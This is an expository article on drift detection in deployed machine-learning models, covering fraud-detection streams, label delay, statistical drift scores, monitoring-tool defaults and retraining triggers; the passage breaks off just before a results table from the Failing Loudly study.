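# Drift detection in production machine learning and whether it predicts the need to retrain

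## Deployed models, data streams and the argument for retraining on drift

A machine learning model finds a rule in past examples and applies it to new ones. A bank, for instance, fits a model to card payments whose outcomes it knows, and the deployed model then gives every new payment a risk score. The rule stays fixed after training while the payments keep changing, as customers take up new habits, criminals try new tricks, and software updates occasionally alter the format of a field. Engineers call these changes *drift*. A model may make more errors after drift, and the usual remedy is *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on more recent data.

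Teams that deploy a model have to decide when to retrain it. Many compute a *drift score*, which measures how far recent data differ from older data, and take a high score as a reason to retrain. Whether it is a good reason depends on the data, the model and the cost of replacing it.

### A fraud model in service

In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their experience at the travel site Booking.com to describe how an anti-fraud department works. The model that screens an online shop's payments is part of a larger decision system, which combines the model's output with rules that human investigators write. The system can let a payment through, ask the customer for more proof, block the payment or send it to an investigator. The model has to make its prediction immediately because the customer is waiting.

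The payments that reach the model in time order form a *data stream*. Each payment has inputs (the amount, the country of the card, the age of the account) and eventually a *label*, either fraud or not fraud. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a case study of e-commerce fraud, explains why the label comes late. A common label is the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money after the cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it. A legitimate payment produces no chargeback, so the shop can only count it as legitimate once enough time has passed without a dispute.

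The time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label is the *label delay*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a delay of several days for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims. It adds that payment companies commonly use an observation period of 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), who built a monitor at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, give a delay of several weeks in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*. The delay also varies from one payment to the next, and *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) uses fraud as its example of a partly random delay.

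Some labels never arrive. When a fraud model blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow, and the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest. Similarly, a lender that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases. When the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions and to the label itself, accuracy on the labelled examples is only out of date. When the model's decisions determine which labels appear, as they do when a fraud model blocks payments, that accuracy is both out of date and biased.

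A retrained model does not go live immediately. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who run deployed models and found that many of their organisations release a new model to growing shares of users in stages, usually between one and four. Engineers review the results of each stage before approving the next. One early stage is shadow mode, in which the new model makes predictions on live traffic while decisions still rely on the old model. The old model stays in service throughout, as Dasari (2026) stresses in *When to Retrain*. A fraud attack can therefore do weeks of damage before chargebacks reveal it, and more while the retrained model is being tested.

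### Kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of the inputs X and the label Y, which describes how often each combination of inputs and label occurs. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives each moment its own distribution and defines a stream as having drift if there is a probability above zero that two moments drawn at random have different distributions. This is equivalent to data and time being statistically dependent, so a stream has drift whenever an example carries any information about when it arrived. The definition is broad enough to include the effect of a seasonal sale.

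The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either can move.

*Input drift* is a change in P(X). For example, before Christmas the shop sells far more gift cards, and more of its customers are new. Many authors call input drift *covariate shift*, but strictly that term also requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed, so that a payment with given details is as likely to be fraud as before.

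The frequency of the labels, P(Y), can also change. In the fraud data of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 3.49% to 3.13% between two periods. Such a change usually also changes P(Y|X) and P(X). Suppose that 20% of frauds and 1% of honest payments go to a newly opened account at night, and that these two figures hold steady. About 42% of the payments with that pattern are fraud at the higher fraud rate, and about 39% at the lower rate, so P(Y|X) changes although the criminals use the same methods. P(X) changes a little too, because the pattern becomes rarer.

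*Concept drift* here means a change in P(Y|X), or how the label depends on the inputs. For example, a gang learns that small, ordinary-looking orders get through and starts placing them with stolen cards. An order that was almost certainly safe last month now carries a fair risk of fraud, though it looks the same. Tax and colleagues call this adversarial drift, because the fraudsters are reacting to the system's decisions, and distinguish it from the natural drift of honest customers. The terms are not used consistently. Pinto and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Hinder and colleagues do the same in their title, but call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift".

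Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. It is *abrupt* when a fraud pattern changes overnight, *gradual* when tastes shift over weeks, and *recurring* when an earlier state returns, as happens every weekend. Hinder and colleagues divide slow drift into incremental drift, in which the distribution itself moves from old to new, and gradual drift, in which examples come from a mixture of the two. These patterns matter for retraining because a model retrained on weekend data may be wrong again once the weekend ends.

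### Score, alarm, degradation and trigger

SAMM, the Feedzai monitor, compares the risk scores that the fraud model outputs in two periods. The *current window* holds the latest payments, by default about half a day's worth. The *reference window* holds roughly the previous three days' worth and represents normal business. SAMM makes a histogram of the risk scores in each window and computes the distance between the two histograms, called the drift score. The score is zero when the histograms match and reaches its maximum when they do not overlap.

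SAMM then compares the drift score with a chosen threshold, such as the 95th percentile of all the drift scores so far. A score above the threshold raises a *drift alarm*. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, about one score in twenty will raise an alarm even in a perfectly steady stream.

*Degradation* is a rise in the deployed model's error on current data. SAMM cannot measure it because the labels needed to calculate the error are still weeks away. Drift that raises the error beyond a stated tolerance is a *harmful shift*.

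The *trigger*, which comes last, is the rule that starts a retraining. It can be a drift alarm, a set date (*scheduled retraining*), a count of new examples or a fall in measured accuracy. A drift alarm does not have to lead to retraining. Pinto and colleagues describe three events that a monitor of this kind should catch: a product that suddenly sells very well, a fraud attack, and a data fault in which a changed interface leaves important fields empty. They suggest making the model less strict for the popular product, making it stricter for the attack, and repairing the software for the fault, and do not include retraining among these responses. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also treats retraining as only one possible response, along with alerting a person and going back to an earlier version of the model.

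### The argument from a high score to retraining

Spelled out, the case for retraining on drift has four premises:

1. A high drift score shows that the data have changed.
2. Changed data mean that the model makes more errors.
3. More errors mean that retraining would help.
4. The help is worth its cost, and retraining on drift beats retraining on a fixed schedule.

If all four hold, a high drift score is a reason to retrain. Writers on the subject often shorten this argument. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) starts by stating that deployed models degrade when data distributions shift, and reports that teams often trigger updates with fixed schedules or static drift thresholds. It criticizes these rules because a setting that works in one period triggers updates too often or too rarely in another. This criticism concerns how the rules are tuned and doesn't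 address the link between drift and degradation.

Timing is a real strength of the argument. Suppose again that an attack begins on Monday morning. SAMM's current window covers half a day, so its drift score can move by Monday night. This can happen even if the fraud model misses the attack and gives every stolen card a low risk score, because a surge of low scores also changes the histogram. The chargebacks arrive over the following weeks. A drift score needs no labels and is available at once, so it can be useful without being right every time when the alternative is to wait weeks for chargebacks.

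There is some evidence for this best case. Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on five real fraud datasets with more than 22 million transactions and sent 100 of its alarm reports to domain experts, who found that it detected useful events. This supports the premise that high scores correspond to real changes, at least sudden ones. Slow drift would be harder to detect because it would also enter the reference window, which trails only a few days behind. However, expert opinions of the reports don't measure the model's errors or how much retraining would have improved it.

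The problems begin with the later premises. The popular product changes the stream a great deal, but a good model may still judge its buyers well. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and say that it depends heavily on the kind of model and the setup. A low drift score also doesn't guarantee that the model is still sound. If the gang's orders look just like honest ones, P(X) barely changes and a score computed on the inputs stays low while the losses mount.

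More errors also do not guarantee that retraining would help. If a broken field causes the errors, retraining on the broken data may only fit the model to the fault. Because of label delay, the payments that raised Monday's drift score have no labels yet, and a model that learns from labelled examples cannot learn the new fraud from them. A team that retrains on Tuesday trains mostly on payments from before the attack. The drift score's main advantage is its speed, which is then of little use for retraining, although it may be very useful to an investigator who can label a sample of the new payments by hand.

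The value of retraining depends on the *retraining gain*, which is the error of the old model minus the error of the retrained model, both measured on the data that follow retraining. The gain can be zero or negative. Even a positive gain has to be weighed against computing, staff time and the risk of a bad release, and compared with what would have happened without the alarm. If a team already retrains every Sunday, an alarm on Saturday lets it retrain only one day earlier.

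The premises only have to hold often enough, not every time, but their failures add up. If each held 90% of the time when the ones before it held, all of them would hold about two-thirds of the time.

### How teams monitor and retrain

Dasari writes that most teams use rules of thumb to decide when to retrain: every night, when a dashboard alarm fires, or when someone notices a problem. Shankar and colleagues give the fullest picture of this practice. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 18 engineers, some at companies with fewer than 100 employees and others at companies with more than 1,000. The engineers worked on products including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and banking.

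The engineers mostly described retraining on a schedule. They retrained some models every hour and others every few months, and no one reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One said the choice was "finger to the wind". Another's team had a model that took three or four hours to train, so they began each run as soon as the last one ended. A third retrained daily so that nobody had to wonder whether the model had gone stale. Several could not retrain without newly labelled data, and one engineer in finance, whose labels came at least two weeks late, had no idea how well the models performed on live data.

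The engineers watched their data closely. They typically checked whether values fell within set bounds, what fraction of a column was missing, and whether each record had the expected columns. The hard part was deciding which readings should trigger an alert, and one engineer said that no one knew how to set those limits. Many complained of alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. One, who typically ignored most alerts, said that "90% of them aren't immediate". At one company, engineers were building a second model to predict which alerts their colleagues would act on.

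*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the same interviews, covers drift in more detail. Engineers tracked distances between historical and live values of each feature, and monitoring so many features produced false alerts. With 100 independent columns and a 1% chance of a false alert on each per day, at least one goes off on 63% of days. The engineers were not much worried about slow, natural drift, because frequent retraining took care of it. They had more trouble with missing or corrupt data, which made performance drop sharply. A few added that drift could cause problems that retraining the model does not fix, such as hand-made features whose category boundaries no longer fit the data.

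This evidence is testimony from 18 people, many of whom the researchers found through their own professional networks, and it is now about five years old. A team that retrains every night also never finds out what drift would have done to a model left alone, so it cannot know whether nightly retraining solved a problem or there was little problem to solve. Still, these engineers used a schedule to decide when to retrain, which is the role the four-premise argument gives to the drift score.

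*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is much broader but less detailed. It reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from the "gray literature", mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Input drift and drift in the model's predictions are among the most commonly monitored properties in these sources. Concept drift is the least common, appearing in two sources. Label delay would roughly explain this, since inputs and predictions can be observed immediately and P(Y|X) cannot. Naveed and colleagues point out that a changed feature distribution need not mean worse performance, and that a stable one does not guarantee that the model is still correct.

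The review also finds that detection and alerting are mostly automated, while people still do most of the setup and diagnosis. Fifteen sources report trouble with thresholds and poor alerts, and fifteen, including some of the same ones, report missing or late labels. The most common complaint, reported by 31 sources, is difficulty in finding the cause of a problem. These are counts of publications, and a tool's website shows what a vendor offers, which may differ from what its customers do. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production. A team that buys a drift monitor and connects it to its retraining job will therefore usually have no published trial of that monitor on a running system.

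## Drift scores for tabular data

In the fraud example, each payment is a row in a table, and each input, such as the amount or the card's country, is a column. Most monitors for tabular data compute a separate drift score for each column. The right score depends first on whether the column's values are numbers, like the amount, or categories, like the country.

### Five scores on one column

Suppose payment amounts in the reference window are spread evenly from €0 to €80, so that four €20 bins each hold 25% of the payments. In the current window, the bins hold 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%, from lowest to highest. In effect, 5% of payments have moved from the lowest bin to the highest.

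The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic* suits numeric columns. It uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of values at or below x, and takes the largest gap between the two windows:

D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

In the example, 25% of the reference payments and 20% of the current ones are at or below €20, a gap of 0.05. The gap is also 0.05 at €40 and €60 and is never larger, so D = 0.05. The KS test converts D into a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution.

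Cumulative shares only make sense for values that have an order. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a column that records whether a customer applied for a loan at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. These values have no natural order, so the KS statistic is hard to use.

The *chi-squared test* is the usual test for categories:

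χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers every category in both windows, and the expected count is what a category would have if the two windows had the same proportions. Suppose the four bins are the categories and each window has 1,000 payments. The bin for the smallest payments holds 250 in the reference window and 200 now, so its expected count is 225 in each. The sum over all four bins is about 10.1, and without drift it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. Dividing by the expected count gives rare categories a lot of weight. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from the documentation of an open-source monitoring library, advises against the test for columns with many rare categories unless the sample is very large.

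The *population stability index* (PSI) works on categories directly and on numbers after binning. With qᵢ for the share of bin i in the reference window and pᵢ for its share now:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. The example gives (−0.05) · ln(0.8) + 0.05 · ln(1.2), or about 0.02. Because of the ratio pᵢ / qᵢ, a small bin can dominate the total. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% adds about 0.10, while one that grows by the same 2.9 points from 25% adds 0.003. If a bin is empty in one window, PSI is infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Some formulas avoid this by leaving out any bin that is empty in the current window, but then a category that vanishes adds nothing.

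*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each window with the average of the two. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), and with M for the average distribution it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The divergence is always finite because M is above zero wherever P or Q is. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69), or 1 with base-2 logarithms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes the ln 2 maximum and recommends the divergence over PSI for numerical stability. Many tools report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon *distance*. In the example, the divergence is about 0.0025 and the distance is about 0.05 (0.06 in base 2). Like PSI, the divergence works for both numeric and categorical columns.

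*Wasserstein distance* is for numeric columns only. It is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)| dx

It also equals the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of the data moved times the distance it moves. Here 5% of the payments move by €60, so W = €3. If the same 5% had moved only into the next bin, W would be €1, while the other four scores would be the same. W has the units of the column, so tools often rescale it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reference amounts, about €23, gives 0.13.

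Wasserstein distance is sensitive to outliers. In a window of 1,000 payments, a single mistyped amount of €1,000,000 adds about €1,000 to the distance and barely changes the other scores. The KS statistic, D, measures only the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can miss changes elsewhere. In a simulated two-peaked column from NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, D is the same whether one peak or both have moved, while Wasserstein distance is larger when both have. NannyML suggests Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein distance for numeric columns and Jensen-Shannon distance for most categorical ones.

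For columns with many categories, it suggests *L-infinity*, the largest change in any one category's share. In one of its simulations, a column had 200 equally common categories and only one grew sharply. L-infinity showed this growth clearly, but the Jensen-Shannon distance and the chi-squared statistic hid it because they also added up small random differences across the other categories.

### The effect of sample size

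At the 5% level, the KS test flags a gap larger than about 1.36 · √(2/n), where n is the number of rows in each window. With 1,000 rows the limit is about 0.061, so the test doesn't flag the example's gap of 0.05. With 100,000 rows the limit is about 0.006, so it does. The test starts to flag this gap at roughly 1,500 rows, although the shift in payments is the same at every sample size.

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the amount of data, so even a small change can produce a tiny p-value in a high-volume stream. The result also depends on the test. At 1,000 rows, the chi-squared test on the four bins flags drift (p ≈ 0.02), but the KS test on the same payments does not (p ≈ 0.16).

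Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers are 50% men when it builds a model and 50.5% men later, with 100,000 customers in each sample. They estimate a KS p-value of 0.15%, which counts as drift at any usual significance level. They expect most practitioners to agree that such a column is stable, and so small a change seems very unlikely to justify retraining.

The test is not making a mistake here. It checks whether the two distributions are exactly equal, and with enough rows it will find that they are not, because real data are never perfectly steady. A team that wants to know whether a change is big enough to matter needs an *effect size*, a measure that does not grow with the number of rows. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, describe one for categories called Cohen's w:

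w = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ )

The four bins give w ≈ 0.14, below 0.2, which counts as small under a common rule of thumb. For small changes, w² is close to PSI (0.14² ≈ 0.02), so PSI is roughly an effect size. This probably explains some of its appeal to banks, which score very large numbers of customers. But "small" and "large" are conventions, and the formula doesn't connect them to a model's errors.

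### Where the PSI cut-offs come from

Teams usually judge PSI against two cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who also named the index. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 means the population is similar enough that no action is required. A value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 signals a material change that may require rebuilding the model.

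A lender may have to wait 12 months to learn which of its new customers default. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe stability scores as a partial check on the model in the meantime, but they note that the scores detect changes in customers' attributes and do not examine how those changes affect predicted defaults.

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) takes the PSI thresholds from a 2006 book by Siddiqi. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses 0.2 instead of 0.25 as the threshold for a severe difference, and sensibly suggests adjusting the thresholds according to how well they match model performance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the thresholds without reference to how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

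Small samples can cause false alarms. If the reference shares are fixed and nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the sample size and B is the number of bins. PSI therefore averages about (B − 1)/n from chance alone. With ten bins and 50 customers, the average is about 9/50 = 0.18, which is in Lewis's middle band. With 10,000 customers, it is about 0.0009.

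Potgieter and colleagues checked this with a million simulated datasets per setting, and counted how often PSI reached 0.25, Lewis's level for rebuilding the model:

| Customers | Ten bins, no change | Ten bins, true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The left column shows a clear problem for small portfolios, since nearly a quarter of the stable ones would get a signal to rebuild. Potgieter and colleagues also count the right column against PSI, because the rule almost never fires at 500 customers despite a moderate shift. That criticism seems weaker. The true index is 0.1, which the larger sample measures more accurately, and a rule with a cut-off of 0.25 should not fire at that level. If a shift of 0.1 matters to a bank, the cut-off is too high for that bank at any sample size.

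They propose setting a tolerance, such as a shift of at most five percentage points in any risk category's share, and testing whether the change exceeds it. The limit for the test then depends on the number of customers and categories. An advantage is that the tolerance also limits the change in the portfolio's expected default rate. If no category's share moves by more than δ, that rate moves by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. With four categories that default at 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, a tolerance of five points allows a change of at most 0.75 points. The calculation assumes that each category's default rate stays the same, so it covers input drift but not concept drift.

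### Default tests and thresholds in monitoring tools

Monitoring tools come with default rules for detecting drift, which many teams presumably never change. The table lists the defaults from Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* (documentation for an open-source library), NannyML's reference pages and Google Cloud's *Monitor features*. The last column applies each rule to the payment amounts from the worked example.

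| Tool | Numeric column | Categorical column | Alarm by default | Payment amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 reference rows | KS test | chi-squared test (z-test if only two values) | p-value below 0.05 | p ≈ 0.16 at 1,000 rows, no alarm |
| Evidently AI, more than 1,000 reference rows | Wasserstein distance, rescaled | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.1 or more | about 0.13, alarm |
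| NannyML, if the user picks a test | KS test | chi-squared test | p-value below 0.05 | alarm above about 1,500 rows |
| NannyML, if the user picks a distance | Jensen-Shannon distance | Jensen-Shannon distance or L-infinity | above 0.1 | about 0.06, no alarm |
| Google Cloud | Jensen-Shannon divergence | L-infinity | 0.3 | below 0.004, no alarm |

The same payments count as drift in one tool and not in another. Evidently AI switches from p-values to distances at 1,000 rows, which is a reasonable way to handle the sample-size problem. But the two rules measure different things, so in this example adding a single reference row triggers an alarm.

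The thresholds in the table are also on different scales. Google Cloud applies its 0.3 to the divergence, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.55, far above the 0.1 that the two libraries use. If a column's values used to be split evenly between two bins and now all fall in one, the divergence is 0.31 in base 2, barely over the threshold, and only 0.22 with natural logarithms. A team that moves from either library to Google Cloud could lose most of its alarms even if its data stay the same.

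The drift score for a numeric column also depends on how its values are binned. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes dividing the range of values into equal intervals. If most payments are below €100 and a few reach €5,000, ten equal intervals put nearly all payments in the first bin, and changes within that bin don't affect the score. Bins that each hold the same share of the reference data avoid this problem.

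NannyML drops missing values before it computes these scores, and Evidently AI notes that its default drift tests do not react when the number of empty values rises. A software update that leaves half of a field empty could therefore trigger no drift alarm if the remaining values look normal. Evidently AI recommends a separate test on the share of missing values.

### Testing many columns

The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study got false alerts from monitoring many features. The number of false alerts grows with the number of columns, and fraud and credit models often have hundreds. If a table has 428 columns and none has changed, testing each at the 5% level gives 428 × 0.05 ≈ 21 false alerts on average. The average is the same if the columns are related to each other, but the alerts then tend to occur together, so one comparison may give few and the next many.

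The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 428 columns, a column is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 428 ≈ 0.00012. This keeps the chance of even one false flag at or below 5%, whether or not the columns are related. DataEval, another testing library, applies the correction by default, according to its *Drift Detection* documentation.

Correcting for tests on all 428 columns makes the KS test less sensitive. With 1,000 rows per window, the smallest gap it flags rises from about 0.061 to about 0.099. A test of one important column alone would flag a real change of 0.08, but the corrected test misses it.

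Ackerman and colleagues describe a milder correction, Holm's method, which gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 428, the next smallest with 0.05 / 427 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, so it never flags fewer columns than Bonferroni does. Controlling the *false discovery rate* is looser still. According to Alibi Detect, a library of drift detectors, it allows an expected fraction of the flags to be false. This suits a person reviewing a list of flagged columns better than it suits a job that starts retraining at the first flag.

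None of these corrections helps with large samples. With 100,000 rows per window, the Bonferroni limit for the KS gap is still only about 0.01, so a tiny but real change can trigger an alarm. The corrections also cover only the tests within one comparison, so a monitor that repeats the comparison daily has more chances to raise a false alarm.

For the table as a whole, Evidently AI by default reports dataset drift when half of the columns have drifted, so 21 false flags among 428 columns would not trigger it. However, the model may depend mainly on five columns, and all five could change completely without triggering it either, because the rule gives every column equal weight regardless of how much the model uses it. A team could instead test only the most important inputs, which also makes the correction for multiple tests much smaller.

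### Changes between columns

Some changes do not show up in any single column. Suppose the shop's long-standing customers tend to place large orders and its new customers small ones, and then the pattern reverses. The shop may still have the same mix of old and new accounts and the same mix of order sizes, so every one-column score stays near zero. But for a fraud model, a large order from a new account is very different from one placed by an old customer.

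NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection* demonstrates this with simulated data. Two columns rise and fall together for 15 weeks, then in the last five weeks one rises when the other falls. KS tests on the separate columns don't detect the change, but two scores that use all columns together show it clearly.

One of them uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. NannyML puts the columns on a common scale, compresses each row to the few directions that hold 65% of the reference data's variance, and then rebuilds it. The drift score is the average distance between the original rows and the rebuilt ones. In the shop example, most reference rows lie near the line where account age and order size are equally far above or below average. A row at (1, 1) is on that line and is rebuilt almost unchanged. After the reversal, a typical row is at (1,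 −1), at right angles to the line, so it is rebuilt as (0, 0), an error of about 1.4. NannyML raises an alarm when the drift score is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the reference data.

PCA can also miss drift. If every row moved from around (1, 1) to around (3, 3), the rows would still lie on the line and the reconstruction error would hardly change, but a KS test on either column would detect the shift. It makes sense to use both kinds of score together.

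The other score comes from a *domain classifier*, a model trained to distinguish reference rows from current rows. NannyML labels the reference rows 0 and the current rows 1, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random current row above a random reference row. A value near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and a value near 1 means it almost always can. This method can detect complicated patterns across many columns. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between whole samples, also compares all columns at once.

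Scores of this kind are harder to act on, because a single number for the whole table does not show which columns changed. Ackerman and colleagues describe a method that searches the reference data for strong relations between columns, such as a formula that predicts salary from experience and education, and checks whether each formula still fits the current data. When one stops fitting, an engineer knows which columns to look at. In experiments with artificial drift, the strongest relations were the most sensitive to it.

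A domain classifier can also separate the windows perfectly when nothing relevant to fraud has changed, if the data include a date column or a customer number that increases with time. NannyML advises against inferring the effect on the model's performance directly from AUROC values, and recommends methods that estimate performance instead.

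## Drift scores for images and text

Suppose the online shop also has one model that sorts product photos by type and another that sorts customers' messages by topic. A small colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers, and a message is a string of words from a vocabulary of many thousands, so neither has columns like the amount of a payment.

### From pixels and words to vectors

Running a separate KS test on every pixel makes small changes harder to detect. With 1,000 photos per window, the Bonferroni correction for 3,072 tests raises the smallest gap that counts as drift from about 0.061 to about 0.108. A bigger problem is that a single pixel means very little. If sellers start to crop their photos more tightly, the distribution of almost every pixel changes even though the products are the same. Similarly, a score based on word counts treats "My parcel never came" and "the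 delivery didn't arrive" as unrelated because they have no word in common.

Tests that compare all the numbers at once also become less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) simulated two clouds of points whose centres were one unit apart along a single axis, then added axes on which the clouds did not differ. At every setting they tried, the tests detected the difference less and less often. Some earlier simulations had moved the centre along every axis, so each added axis made the difference easier to detect, and their results suggested that the number of dimensions hardly matters.

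The usual solution has three steps. First, a neural network (the *encoder*) turns each photo or message into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A good encoder gives the two complaints about the parcel similar vectors. Second, if the vectors are still too long for the amount of data, a method such as PCA shortens them. Third, a test compares the reference vectors with the current ones, which can be a KS test on each coordinate or a test on whole vectors.

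### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the best-known score for whole vectors. It compares how similar examples are within each window with how similar they are across the two. If nothing has changed, a current message should be about as similar to the reference messages as to other current ones.

A function called the *kernel* measures the similarity of two vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

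k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²)

It is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width γ sets how quickly it falls. For m reference vectors x and n current vectors y, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give this estimate:

MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums exclude pairs where i = j. The score is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average within the current window, minus twice the average between the two windows.

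For example, suppose each message's embedding is a single number. The reference messages are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the current ones are at 4, 5, 6 and 7, and γ is 3. The average similarity is about 0.72 within each window and 0.26 between the two, so MMD² ≈ 0.72 + 0.72 − 2 × 0.26 ≈ 0.92.

A *permutation test* checks whether 0.92 is higher than chance alone would usually produce. It pools the eight messages, splits them at random into two groups of four, and recomputes MMD². Repeating this many times shows which scores are normal when the group labels mean nothing. The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the real one. Eight messages can be split into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped reach 0.92, so p = 2/70 ≈ 0.03. Splitting the numbers alternately (0, 2, 4, 6 against 1, 3, 5, 7) gives about −0.28.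 The score can be negative because it is an unbiased estimate of a quantity that may be zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This does not hold for every kernel. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails.

The kernel's width, γ, also affects the score. At γ = 0.1, no two of the eight messages count as similar, so every split into two windows scores about zero and the test can't detect drift. At γ = 100, all of them count as nearly identical and the score drops to 0.003. The permutation test still gives p ≈ 0.03, but a kernel this wide compares little more than the averages of the two windows. A fixed threshold on MMD is therefore meaningful only if the kernel also stays fixed.

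Most teams set γ to the median distance between pairs of points, which is 3 in the example. Reddi and colleagues found that this rule gave the most sensitive test in one of their simulations, but much larger widths worked better in another. In *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) instead choose the kernel that maximizes the test's estimated chance of detecting a difference.

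MMD compares every pair of examples, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Doubling both windows quadruples the computation, and the permutation test adds more.

### The classifier two-sample test

The domain classifier described for tabular data also works on images and text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) turn it into a formal test in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Instead of AUROC, they use the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples as the drift score, and they compute a p-value for that accuracy.

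Without drift, the classifier's accuracy is close to chance (50%), with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)) for n test examples. At the 5% significance level, accuracy must exceed about 52.6% to count as drift with 1,000 test examples, or about 58% with 100.

The score is easy to understand, and the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the current window show what has changed. But examples used for training can't be used for testing, and a flexible classifier can find subtle differences but needs more training data. If the best available classifier reaches 55% accuracy on some drift, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula the test detects that drift about 26% of the time with 100 test examples and 94% of the time with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that accuracy is also a coarse measure, since each prediction only counts as right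 or wrong.

The test detects large differences well with little data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to distinguish conference papers on different subjects, such as deep learning and neuroscience. The test detected the difference every time for all five pairs of subjects, with between 138 and 394 test papers. MMD detected it 88% to 100% of the time.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many combinations of these steps, and later studies use their work as a starting point. Their main experiments used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photos of ten kinds of objects and animals). They left the reference images unchanged and altered the others by adding noise, by rotating, moving or enlarging them, or by making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They also removed images of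 one class. Most alterations came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

They tested raw pixels and several shorter representations. PCA, random projections and *autoencoders*, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, each reduced an image to 32 numbers. They also used the *outputs* of an ordinary image classifier trained on the original task, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. For each representation, they ran either MMD or a separate KS test on each number with the Bonferroni correction. They also tried a domain classifier.

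The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of these combinations detected at the 5% level, averaged over five random splits of the data.

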